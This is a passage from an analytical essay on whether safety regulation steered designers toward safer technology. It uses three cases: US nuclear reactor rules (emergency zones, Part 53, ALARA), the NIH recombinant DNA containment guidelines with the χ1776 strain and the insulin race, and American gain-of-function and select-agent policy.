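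EPRI, the utilities' research institute, wrote requirements for the next generation of plants that included a core-damage frequency below 10⁻⁵ per year, ten times stricter than the NRC's benchmark. Utilities had good financial reasons to want this, because the accident at Three Mile Island had turned a three-month-old reactor into a cleanup job costing about $1 billion.

Cost also mattered, and regulation may have influenced it indirectly. The NRC holds safety equipment to stricter standards than ordinary equipment and requires backups for it, which makes pumps and emergency generators expensive. A passive plant needs fewer of them. Westinghouse advertised that its design had about half as many safety valves as a conventional plant and 80% less safety-grade piping. But the size of the AP1000 was a purely commercial decision. The NRC certified the smaller AP600 in 1999, but nobody ordered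 one, so Westinghouse nearly doubled the output to make the electricity cheaper.

At least one rule changed the design directly. In 2009 the NRC began requiring new reactors to cope with the impact of a large airliner, so Westinghouse redesigned the building that surrounds the containment vessel. The rule made the new reactor even safer, but it also added a cost that did not apply to older and probably more dangerous competitors, because plants already in service were exempt.

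The AP1000's construction record is poor. China's first four entered service in 2018 and 2019, several years late. The two at Vogtle in Georgia followed in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. Utilities in South Carolina abandoned another pair in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy the same year. The problems arose mainly because construction began before the detailed design was complete and factories struggled to make the prefabricated sections, rather than because of passive cooling. Still, any savings from the simpler safety systems were small next to the overruns, and a utility choosing a power plant has to consider the total cost.

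### An emergency zone sized by dose

Each large American reactor has a zone about ten miles in radius where officials must be ready to evacuate or shelter people quickly. A second zone, about fifty miles in radius, is meant to protect people from contaminated food and water. The ten-mile distance comes from a 1978 study of the radiation doses that accidents at large light-water plants could cause, so it makes little sense for a reactor with a fiftieth of the fuel.

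Since December 18, 2023, smaller and newer types of reactor have had an alternative way to set their emergency planning zone. The developer calculates the dose that people at various distances could receive in the 96 hours after a release, taking into account how likely each accident is, how much radioactive material would escape and how fast, and the weather. The zone covers the area where the dose could exceed 1 rem, about the dose from a hundred chest X-rays, and where people would need prompt protection planned in advance. If the zone fits inside the site boundary, the NRC does not require a dedicated off-site emergency plan. The operator still has to run drills, examine hazards from neighboring facilities and describe how officials would keep contaminated food and water from reaching people.

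A simplified calculation shows what a developer gains from reducing a possible release. Suppose an older plant just justifies the ten-mile zone, and that dose falls with distance to the power of 1.5. The radius of the zone is then:

    radius = 10 miles × (release ÷ older plant's release)^(2/3)

| Release compared with the older plant | Radius of zone | Area of zone |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 10 miles | 314 square miles |
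| One tenth | 2.2 miles | 15 square miles |
| One hundredth | 0.46 miles | 0.7 square miles |

If the site boundary is half a mile from the reactor, the developer avoids off-site planning by reducing the release to about a hundredth. Reducing it to a thousandth has no further benefit under this rule.

The NRC estimates that the rule will save industry and the agency a combined net total of between $7.98 million and $14.9 million, depending on how heavily it discounts future years. That is far less than the many hundreds of millions of dollars a single applicant may spend on tests and paperwork. The savings are small partly because developers could already request a smaller zone through an exemption, so the rule mostly makes an existing option quicker and more predictable. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, used the exemption process for its Clinch River site before the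 rule existed. A small zone could be worth much more commercially if it lets a company build beside a factory that needs heat or avoid years of negotiation with county officials.

The NRC limited the option in a way that does not quite match how safe a reactor is. It excluded light-water reactors licensed to produce more than 1,000 megawatts of heat, reasoning that they already had a working framework and that their owners had shown little interest in changing it. This ruled out the AP1000, the most famous passive reactor, which produces about 3,400 megawatts of heat. The limit does not apply to reactors with other coolants.

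Relying on the developer's own calculation also carries a risk. Emergency planning exists partly in case the engineers are wrong about the reactor. If the NRC uses the same mistaken analysis to conclude both that a large release is next to impossible and that nobody nearby needs a plan, one error removes two layers of protection. The NRC reviews the analysis, but a new type of reactor has little operating history to check it against.

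The dates are evidence that the rule didn't change what anyone designed. By 2009 and 2010, designers of small reactors were already telling the NRC that emergency zones mattered to them, because they expected their plants to release less radioactive material. In a 2013 paper, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, proposed a way to calculate smaller zones based on safety features the designs already had. The rule came a decade later. Small passive reactors seem to have created a demand for the rule, and nobody appears to have documented a reactor whose design changed because of it.

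Designers may have responded to the prospect of such a rule, since in 1993 the NRC's commissioners told their staff to stay open to simpler emergency planning for reactors with greater safety margins. But EPRI had already published its requirements for passive plants three years earlier. Showing that the rule or its prospect had an effect would require records of a company accepting a smaller core or an extra barrier to keep the 1-rem line inside its fence. NuScale, an American developer of small light-water reactors, did the opposite. It raised the output of each reactor module from 50 to 77 megawatts of electricity to improve the economics, even though more power means more radioactive material in the core.

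### Part 53

In March 2026, well before the deadline at the end of 2027, the NRC finished Part 53, the licensing framework that Congress had ordered in 2019, according to *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) in Nuclear News, the American Nuclear Society's magazine. The rules took effect on April 29, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Mandates Biannual Emergency Prep for U.S. Nuclear Reactors*. Part 53 is voluntary, so a company can still apply under Part 50 or Part 52.

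The NRC calls the new rules "technology-inclusive". An older rule, by contrast, limits the metal tubes that hold the fuel in a light-water reactor to 2,200°F after a loss of coolant. In some molten-salt reactors the fuel is dissolved in the salt, so there are no tubes, but the developer still has to ask for an exemption from the limit. The version of Part 53 that the NRC proposed in 2024 starts from the need to keep radioactive material from escaping, which applies to every reactor. The developer works out what could go wrong with its own reactor, estimates how likely and how harmful each accident would be, and shows that its safety features keep the doses and risks within set limits. The final rule also scales security requirements to the hazard.

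The main argument for Part 53 is that it saves time and money. Jeremy Bowen, an NRC official, expects reviews to take at most 18 months and applications to cost at most half as much. Nuclear News reports that a 2023 draft analysis estimated net savings of $53.6 million to $68.2 million for one applicant and the agency. If an application costs $500 million to prepare, those savings are a little over a tenth of that cost.

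Developers and their allies criticized earlier drafts of Part 53 as too rigid, and some called them unusable. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, says the final version addresses many of these complaints. The safety objection is almost the opposite, that the rule relies heavily on risk analysis, which is least reliable for reactors that nobody has operated. A fixed temperature limit is crude, but an inspector can check it without relying on a long chain of estimated probabilities. The rule took effect in April 2026 and reviews are expected to take up to 18 months, so it cannot yet have much of a record to settle the argument.

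Part 53 does less to favor safer designs than the emergency-planning rule does. It reduces a cost that fell on every reactor without water cooling, whether it was safer or more dangerous than a light-water plant. A sodium-cooled design whose coolant can catch fire gets the same relief from rules written for water-cooled reactors as a helium-cooled design. Reducing that cost is useful if the best of these unfamiliar designs are safer, but the safety limits then have to screen out the rest.

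### Executive Order 14300

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on May 23, 2025. According to the NRC's radiation proposal, the order aims to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050, and it requires a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations. The table shows the main rule changes of 2026 apart from Part 53. Some also respond to acts of Congress.

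| Subject | Main change | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Microreactors | Operating licenses possible within six months to a year | Proposed in April |
| Reactor licensing and siting | Flexible alternatives at nearly every stage of a plant's life | Proposed in July |
| Radiation protection | Drops "as low as reasonably achievable", keeps dose limits | Proposed in July |
| Demonstration reactors | Applicants can use test data from federal programs | Final in October |
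| Advisory committee | Outside experts concentrate on new or safety-significant issues | Direct final rule announced in November |

The demonstration-reactor rule covers projects run with the Department of Energy or the Department of War, formerly Defense. Applicants can use results from these projects but must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. This could especially help unfamiliar designs, which lack the past tests that light-water developers can draw on. The rule was the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC finalized under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor* (2026).

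So neither of the large July proposals was final on October 22. In February, the NRC planned to publish the final licensing rule on November 23, but by August it expected to publish it in December, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026). The American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT) notes that the radiation rule could take effect in early 2027 if the NRC adopts it.

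### Dropping "as low as reasonably achievable"

For about fifty years, American radiation rules have combined dose limits with a duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, even below those limits. The limits are 5 rem a year for a worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public. ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero. If that is right, no dose is entirely safe, and even small doses are worth avoiding when doing so is cheap.

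The NRC wants to remove the second layer and keep the limits. A "graded approach" would replace that layer, with duties that begin at set levels of expected dose. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) describes the agency's example, in which radiation training starts at 0.1 rem a year and individual monitoring at 0.5 rem. Workers could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if their five-year average stayed below it. The allowed dose from radioactive releases to the environment would rise from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year. A plant's operator could propose a higher level, up to 0.1 rem, if it showed that reducing the releases would cost too much.

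Nieh's main reason is that nobody knows what "reasonably" requires. According to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), he said designers of new reactors face a "moving target" when they decide how much shielding to install. The NRC argues that some people have read ALARA as a demand to keep reducing doses with no sensible stopping point. It expects little change at existing plants, and points out that work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive, so operators have their own reasons to keep doses down.

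Critics reply that ALARA already allows for cost. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) quotes Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who thinks the NRC should improve the principle rather than abolish it. The NRC once made the critics' argument itself when it rejected petitions to drop ALARA, saying that operators needed to take reasonable measures but did not have to reach an absolute minimum. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, favors more clarity but had expected the agency to define "reasonable" and keep the principle.

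Another difficulty is the American dose limit for workers, which is 5 rem a year, while the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average of 2. The NRC earlier decided not to match the international figure because actual doses were already low. Kathryn Higley, president of the national council on radiation protection, says the United States may need to match it if it drops ALARA. This seems right, since ALARA helped keep doses far below the American limit.

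The NRC has limited scientific support. Results so far from two large studies of radiation workers support a roughly linear link between cumulative dose and some cancers, even at low doses. The agency concedes that no alternative model is ready for regulators to use. It estimates that the higher limit on releases would raise the risk of fatal cancer from 4 to 9 in 10,000 for people exposed at the full level for 70 years. Almost nobody would receive that much exposure, because the calculation assumes someone living at the plant's property line.

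The expected savings are also small, about $9.53 million a year for the whole industry. Even if all of this went to the roughly 90 operating power reactors, each would save only about $100,000 a year. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University who considers the proposal broadly consistent with current science, told Nuclear News that workers might demand higher pay if their doses rose, which could cancel out the savings.

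The proposal would weaken one incentive for safer design. Under ALARA, a designer who can cheaply reduce a dose is supposed to do so even when the plant already meets the limit. Under the graded approach, a design that exposes workers to 0.02 rem a year would have no regulatory advantage over one that exposes them to 0.09 rem, because both are below the first threshold. Designs just above a threshold would still gain from getting below it.

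### Whether lighter rules still favor the safer reactor

Cutting licensing costs can shrink the safer design's cost advantage, depending on how the regulator does it. Suppose licensing costs $200 million for a reactor that can release very little radioactive material and $300 million for a more dangerous one. If the NRC takes $100 million off both, the safer design keeps its $100 million advantage. If it halves both costs, the advantage falls to $50 million. Both changes would encourage companies to build more reactors, but the second would also weaken their incentive to choose the safer one.

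Only some measures in the July licensing package depend on the hazard. Longer license renewals and simpler quality-assurance rules would help safe and less safe designs alike. The draft analysis in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* puts the package's total net savings at $1.86 billion before discounting but doesn't give the share that would go to the safest designs. Microreactors might get more relief than large plants, but the NRC says in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) that microreactor requirements should stay in proportion to the potential hazard.

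Emergency planning could become a better incentive for safer designs. The NRC (2026) proposes to let all types of reactors use performance-based planning, with emergency zones suited to each plant. If it applies the 1-rem test just as strictly to large reactors, an AP1000 could qualify for a smaller zone because of its safety features, while an older plant that could release more radioactive material would need a larger one. But much of that difference could disappear if the NRC also lets operators of older plants use more forgiving assumptions.

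The siting proposal is harder to judge. The NRC would still prefer sites with few people nearby, but would allow denser areas when an assessment of risks and benefits to society justified it. A very safe reactor would pass that assessment more easily, but so might a less safe one in a city that badly needed electricity. The NRC has not yet written guidance on how to weigh the risks against the benefits.

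All hazard-based rules need someone to check the developer's claims about the hazard. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, does part of that work. The November rule would concentrate its reviews on first-of-a-kind designs and other safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The experts would then focus on the areas where mistakes are most likely. But a company repeating a familiar light-water design could avoid much of the review that a company with a new and possibly safer reactor would still face.

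## Recombinant DNA: containment rules and the weakened laboratory strain

In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, let scientists work under lighter requirements if they used a less hazardous design, in this case a living bacterium. Reactor designers later got a similar arrangement under the emergency-planning rule. The NIH rules came only about three years after the technology, before anyone had a product to sell.

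Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources. In a typical 1970s experiment, they used enzymes to cut a gene out of one organism's DNA and splice it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They then put the plasmid into *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. As the bacteria multiplied, they copied the foreign gene and sometimes also made the protein it encodes. Stanley Cohen of Stanford University, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and their colleagues introduced the method in 1973.

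### The 1974 pause and the Asilomar conference

Biologists worried that bacteria carrying foreign genes might escape from a laboratory and make people, animals or plants ill. The host they knew best was *E. coli*, and strains of it also live in human intestines. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have. The other would give them DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. Cohen and Boyer were among the letter's eleven signers.

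In February 1975 about 150 people, including 16 journalists and four lawyers, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA experiments should go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the likely hazard, but that nobody should yet attempt the most dangerous ones. NIH used their recommendations until June 23, 1976, when it issued its own guidelines. According to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, these were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

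*Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern, 1995), a study of the race to make insulin in bacteria, calls the pause a two-year moratorium, although the 1974 letter covered only certain experiments. During that time biologists made great progress in two safer lines of research, reading DNA sequences and building genes from chemicals. The pause doesn't explain why researchers took up gene synthesis, at least. The group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that built an artificial gene needed nine years and 24 postdoctoral researchers, so it must have started long before anyone proposed a pause.

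### Stronger walls or a weaker host

The guidelines combined two kinds of protection, which Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, sets out in detail. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. It had four levels:

- **P1** was an ordinary laboratory, where people could work on an open bench and even draw liquid into a pipette by mouth.
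- **P2** banned mouth pipetting and restricted access during experiments.
- **P3** required controlled entry, air that flowed inward from the corridor, and safety cabinets for work with open vessels.
- **P4** was an isolated facility with airlocks, sealed cabinets, treatment of air and waste, and a shower for everyone who left.

Biological containment relies on a host and plasmid that survive poorly outside the laboratory. The lowest level, EK1, used K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, with a plasmid that could not transfer itself to other bacteria. K-12 does not normally settle in the human gut, but it can pass through it alive.

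For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacterium, the plasmid or both, so that no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA under conditions that imitated the natural environment. The same limit appears in *Appendix I* of the guidelines' 2002 edition. EK3 systems had to meet it in tests on animals, including humans or other primates.

The EK2 standard suited small accidents. If someone spilled a million cells of a strain that barely met it, the foreign DNA would have about a 1% chance of surviving. But ten liters of dense culture contains roughly ten trillion cells, which would leave about 100,000 survivors. The guidelines set a separate limit of ten liters for DNA known to make harmful products.

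The table shows the levels for "shotgun" experiments, in which scientists insert a random mixture of an organism's DNA fragments.

| Source of the foreign DNA | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Humans and other primates | P4 + EK2, or P3 + EK3 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 + EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 + EK2 |
| Harmless plants | P2 + EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that do not swap genes with *E. coli* | P3 + EK1, or P2 + EK2 |
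| Harmless bacteria that do | P1 + EK1 |

A scientist who used a weaker host could therefore avoid the cost of a more secure laboratory. Researchers studying bacteria that do not swap genes with *E. coli* could use ordinary K-12 in a P3 laboratory or a disabled strain in a P2 one. An EK3 host would have made P4 unnecessary for human DNA, but nobody had submitted one for certification by January 1977, so that work had to be done in one of the few P4 facilities.

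The rules also allowed lower containment for purified DNA. A scientist who purified a fragment of bird DNA to 99%, and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes, could go down one step in either physical or biological containment.

For experiments with unpurified DNA from mammals or birds, the guidelines required an EK2 host even in a P4 laboratory, but NIH had not yet certified one when it issued them. This was technology forcing, which means setting a standard that existing products cannot meet so that someone has to invent one that can. NIH also banned some experiments outright, such as cloning the gene for botulinum toxin, and later rules on dangerous pathogens set similar limits.

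The guidelines were a condition of funding rather than a law. They originally bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies agreed to impose them on their own grantees, but private companies could ignore them. Singer expected most companies to comply voluntarily.

NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) stated that the hazards "may be guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon", but that nobody could know them without experimental data. NIH knew of no case in which the technique had created a hazardous organism.

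NIH also expected foreign genes to burden most bacteria. It calculated that a strain making up 90% of a population, but growing 10% more slowly than its natural competitor, would fall to one cell in a million after about 200 generations, or little more than a week if the bacteria divide every hour. The calculation does not rule out the spread of a gene for antibiotic resistance, which could help its host survive.

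### The strain χ1776

At Asilomar, the geneticist Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama proposed a self-destructing strain of *E. coli* and volunteered to build it, according to Time's *Making a Safer Microbe*. This was more than a year before the guidelines created a demand for such a strain. He also helped write the guidelines as a member of NIH's advisory committee. In September 1976 he filed a patent application, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, that covered the new strain and its relatives.

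Curtiss named the strain χ1776, after the year of American independence. He disabled it in several ways so that a single mutation could not restore it. It cannot make diaminopimelic acid, which it needs for its cell wall, or thymine, which it needs for its DNA. Bile salts and ultraviolet light also harm it. It could not survive passage through the gut even in germ-free rats, which have no bacteria to compete with it, according to *D-Alanine-Controlled Transient Intestinal Mono-Colonization with Non-Laboratory-Adapted Commensal E. coli Strain HS*.

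NIH had certified χ1776 for use with two plasmids by January 1977, within about seven months of the guidelines but nearly two years after Asilomar. At the time, biologists who wanted to clone mammalian genes in plasmids had no other certified host.

The strain was awkward to use. DSMZ's *DSM 3804*, a culture collection's data sheet, lists five nutrients that users have to supply. They also have to grow it at 30°C because 37°C, the usual temperature for *E. coli*, harms it. Even traces of detergent left on washed glassware can harm it. But it takes up foreign DNA readily.

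Making the host easier to work with could also make it less safe. Scientists designed another strain, DP50, to be sturdier in the laboratory, but it also survived better in the gut. When researchers gave germ-free animals more than ten million cells, mutants that had regained the ability to make diaminopimelic acid colonized the gut permanently.

### Insulin and the uncertified plasmid

People with diabetes then depended on insulin from animals, so human insulin made by bacteria could have a large market. Stern follows three groups that tried to create such bacteria. William Rutter and Howard Goodman's laboratories at UCSF and Walter Gilbert's at Harvard started with messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery. They used an enzyme to copy it into complementary DNA. Genentech, which Boyer had just founded with the investor Robert Swanson,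 planned to build the gene from chemicals instead.

The UCSF group began with the rat insulin gene, for which the guidelines required P3 and EK2. In January 1977 it used pBR322, a plasmid from Boyer's laboratory. The guidelines required NIH's advisory committee to approve a plasmid and the agency's director to certify it, but the director had not yet certified pBR322. Rutter's group stopped when he learned of the problem, but it did not officially tell NIH. It then repeated the experiment with pMB9, another of Boyer's plasmids, which NIH had certified by then, and announced its success that spring. The earlier experiment became public only in the autumn.

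Betlach (2002), in *Early Cloning and Recombinant DNA Technology at Herbert W. Boyer's UCSF Laboratory*, thinks the violation was probably a mistake. She had created pMB9 as a technician in the laboratory, and colleagues often phoned her to ask whether they could use pBR322. She would tell them it was approved, and they may not have realized they also needed certification. Some people doubted that the group could have repeated the work in about three weeks. Betlach found it plausible because Axel Ullrich, who did the cloning, already had the materials and worked day and night. She also said she had no firsthand evidence.

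The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were asking how the UCSF group had worked so fast under strict rules while a Harvard group was taking much longer. Breaking the rules may have had little to do with the difference in speed. Stern recounts that Gilbert's collaborators could not yet supply the insulin gene, and that Gilbert eventually replaced the graduate student who was trying to get bacteria to use foreign genes.

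The violation probably added no danger either. Boyer's laboratory had developed pBR322 as a smaller, more convenient successor to pMB9. NIH certified it on July 6, 1977, more than five months after the group had used it. That was a long wait for researchers in a race, and NIH's own advisers had already approved the plasmid.

### The advantage of a synthetic gene

The rules became much stricter when the groups moved from rat to human insulin. Stern writes that only military biological-warfare laboratories had adequate containment for human genetic material. Gilbert's group went to Porton Down, a British military research center, for a month. Ullrich went to France, where the containment rules were slightly looser and the drug company Eli Lilly had a suitable laboratory. He failed, partly because his materials became contaminated on the journey. In both cases the American rules moved the experiment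 abroad without changing its design.

Genentech's scientists worked in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco. According to Stern, the guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA, so Genentech needed only minimal precautions. In 1978 it became the first to produce human insulin, and it reached a royalty agreement with Lilly.

The rules helped this approach succeed, but they don't seem to be why Genentech chose it. Its partners at the City of Hope medical center near Los Angeles, Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, had put a short piece of synthetic DNA into bacteria before Genentech funded them. Itakura then cut the time needed to build a gene from years to weeks. A company needed only a gene that worked, whereas the university groups preferred complementary DNA because they could also use it to learn how genes are regulated.

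Genentech's lighter treatment partly reflected the lower risk of its work. NIH was strict about human DNA because a random mixture might include unknown harmful genes, or viruses hidden in the tissue it came from. A gene that chemists assemble from a known sequence has neither problem. It is much like a cloned fragment that scientists have thoroughly characterized and found free of harmful genes. P2 and EK1 containment was enough for such fragments, and minimal precautions were not far below that level.

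However, a bacterium with a working insulin gene makes the same protein regardless of where the gene came from, and NIH had listed hormones among the proteins that might do harm if escaped bacteria produced them. Anyone worried about insulin-making bacteria in the gut had no reason to treat Genentech's version more leniently.

The guidelines' definition also doesn't clearly support the exemption. NIH defined recombinant DNA as DNA segments that were joined outside a cell and can replicate in a host, which appears to include a synthetic gene in a plasmid. But NIH assigned containment mainly by the organism the DNA came from, and a synthetic gene did not come from one. Human complementary DNA of 99% purity had its containment lowered by only one step, from P4 to P3 with an EK2 host, while a fully synthetic gene was exempt. The difference in risk between them can't justify such different treatment.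 Later editions of the guidelines treat synthetic DNA like its natural counterpart if it is likely to yield a harmful product.

Genentech could also have legally ignored the guidelines because it had no federal money. Its academic partners were less free to do so if they had federal grants, so the guidelines' treatment of synthetic DNA still mattered.

### Why NIH relaxed the rules

NIH loosened the guidelines in December 1978 and several times afterward. Most research with K-12 strains is now exempt, according to UC San Diego's *Escherichia coli Strains and NIH Guidelines*.

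This could mean the rules worked as intended. NIH had deliberately set containment high at first, and promised to review it at least once a year as evidence came in. Some of that evidence came from direct tests. In one, NIH scientists gave mice K-12 bacteria carrying the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself.

Another possibility is that the scientists at Asilomar overestimated the danger. Johnson, a senior scientist at Eli Lilly, points out that most of those invited were molecular biologists. In his account, the rules inevitably became looser once specialists in infectious disease, containment and risk assessment took part and laboratories gained practical experience. Lilly stood to profit from looser rules, but Curtiss came to a similar view. He had supported the original moratorium, but by 1977 he considered experiments with ordinary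 K-12 harmless. His *Letter from Roy Curtiss III to Maxine Singer* (1977), written only months after NIH certified χ1776, called for lower containment.

Both explanations are partly right. NIH already knew in 1976 that K-12 rarely settles in the human gut, and cited experiments done on people the year before. To that extent, it could have been more lenient from the start. But it had little evidence about K-12 carrying foreign genes, and getting that evidence required experiments. The lack of accidents in the early years doesn't settle the question, because containment may have helped prevent them.

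Asilomar lacked specialists in infectious disease, and hardly anyone there represented the public. The organizers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. NIH consulted more widely the following year, bringing in advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. Wider consultation sometimes brought calls for stricter rules. Most of the critics who wrote to NIH about a 1975 draft of the guidelines thought it too lax.

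Once NIH accepted ordinary K-12 for most work, biologists had little reason to put up with χ1776. According to *Safety by design*, even some industrial users had adopted it, but users eventually switched to strains that were easier to handle. Many of today's laboratory strains also depend on nutrients they cannot make. Biologists have reason to keep this weakness because it helps them pick out the cells that have taken up a plasmid.

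Safety is a stronger motive when bacteria are meant to leave the laboratory. *Engineered Escherichia coli as a microbial cell factory for intracellular protein delivery* describes strains that researchers are developing to treat cancer. Some need diaminopimelic acid to survive, as χ1776 did.

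## Dangerous pathogens and mirror bacteria: closing a line of research

NIH's 1976 guidelines let biologists keep cloning most genes if they used a weak enough host. But American officials have tried to stop some experiments on dangerous germs altogether. These experiments are usually called gain-of-function research because they give a virus or microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily or infecting a new species. Scientists do them to predict how natural strains might evolve and to prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an altered strain could escape from a laboratory, or that someone could copy the work to make a weapon.

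### From bird flu in ferrets to a funding ban

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. NIH had helped fund both projects. The altered viruses already existed, so the dispute that followed was mostly about who should be allowed to read about them. The US government's biosecurity advisers asked the journals to leave out key details, then changed their minds in March 2012, and both papers came out in full that year. Influenza researchers also voluntarily paused this kind of work for about a year.

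The policies that followed all relied on the government's control of research money.

| Policy | Research covered | Who decided | Effect on projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 funding pause | Work that could make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or easier to spread | The White House and NIH | 21 projects affected, 10 of them later exempted |
| 2017 review framework | Work expected to enhance a germ that could cause a pandemic | The funding agency, advised by a health department committee | Three proposals reviewed in the first few years |
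| 2024 policy | A wider range of germs and experiments | Universities and funding agencies, with extra review for the riskiest work | Replacement ordered the day before it was due to start |
| 2025 executive order | "Dangerous" gain-of-function research | Funding agencies, directed by the White House | 40 NIH projects suspended, more added later |
| 2026 policy | Seven kinds of result, with any harmful biological agent | Funding agencies, advised by a new independent body | The 40 projects stay suspended |

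The 2014 pause applied to new federal funding. According to BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014), the government also asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever was funding them, while two expert bodies reassessed the risks. The 2017 framework ended the pause, and its reviewers later approved new work by both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups. The pause caused a delay of several years in the research that had started the controversy but did not change its direction.

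The 2024 policy would have sent more studies to special review, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes it as narrower than an earlier proposal. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the government's approach, gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He thought it was much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. Universities had prepared for the policy to take effect on May 6, 2025, but on May 5 President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*).

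The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, more than ten months after that deadline. It bars federal money for research that seeks any of seven results, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, if the consequences for society could be serious. The seven include making an agent more harmful, helping it to spread, changing which species it infects, weakening vaccines against it and recreating an extinct one. Earlier policies relied on lists of germs, but this one covers any agent that can cause harm, so scientists have to judge for themselves whether an experiment falls under it.

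A second category, "potential" dangerous research, can still get funding after the independent body reviews it. The scientist must submit a plan to change the experiment so that none of the seven results will occur. As written, this is the clearest attempt at redirection in the series, because the scientist keeps the grant by choosing a safer experiment. But its effect depends heavily on how reviewers interpret the policy. Lipsitch told Science that possible readings "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, points out that researchers often can't predict what an experiment will produce, and that this is why they run it.

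If the suspensions were meant to move scientists from dangerous work to safer work, they don't look well aimed so far, because they have stopped some of the safer work too. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of the Science report, says that about half of the 40 suspended projects concern tuberculosis, which experts don't usually see as a likely source of a dangerous outbreak because it spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Other suspended projects study antibodies and don't use live pathogens. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 affected tuberculosis grants in 2025, many of them looking for new targets for drugs and vaccines. It also cites a letter in which NIH's deputy director flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

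The policy was only partly in place in late 2026. The independent body was due in October and the funding agencies' guidance in mid-November. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspensions continue until both the guidance and the review system exist. Private laboratories that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules, although ignoring them may hurt a later application for federal funds. The government concedes that stopping all such research would require a new law.

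### Did researchers turn to safer work?

Some of these experiments have safer substitutes. A virologist can use a weakened strain, study one viral protein alone, or work with a pseudovirus, a harmless particle that carries the surface protein of a dangerous virus but can't multiply. Lipsitch and Alison Galvani argued for such alternatives in 2014, shortly before the funding pause. These methods can answer many questions about vaccines and drugs, but they can't show whether a complete virus would spread from one animal to another.

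Virologists were using pseudoviruses long before the 2014 funding pause because they could handle them in ordinary laboratories, so any later growth in this work may not be due to the pause. A fair test would compare how quickly safer methods spread among influenza and coronavirus researchers with how quickly they spread among people studying viruses that the pause did not cover, but nobody seems to have published one.

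There is better evidence on an older set of American laws, which restrict who may hold the most dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents. The first rules, which took effect in 1997 after a man with white supremacist ties ordered plague bacteria by mail, covered only transfers between laboratories. After somebody mailed anthrax spores in 2001, killing five people, Congress also restricted possession and required laboratories to register and to check their staff.

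Dias, Casman and two colleagues studied the laws' effects in a 2010 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, comparing published research on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus before and after 2002. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws did not cover. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives their figures for research papers per million dollars of funding.

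| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | −82% |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | −57% |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | −35% |

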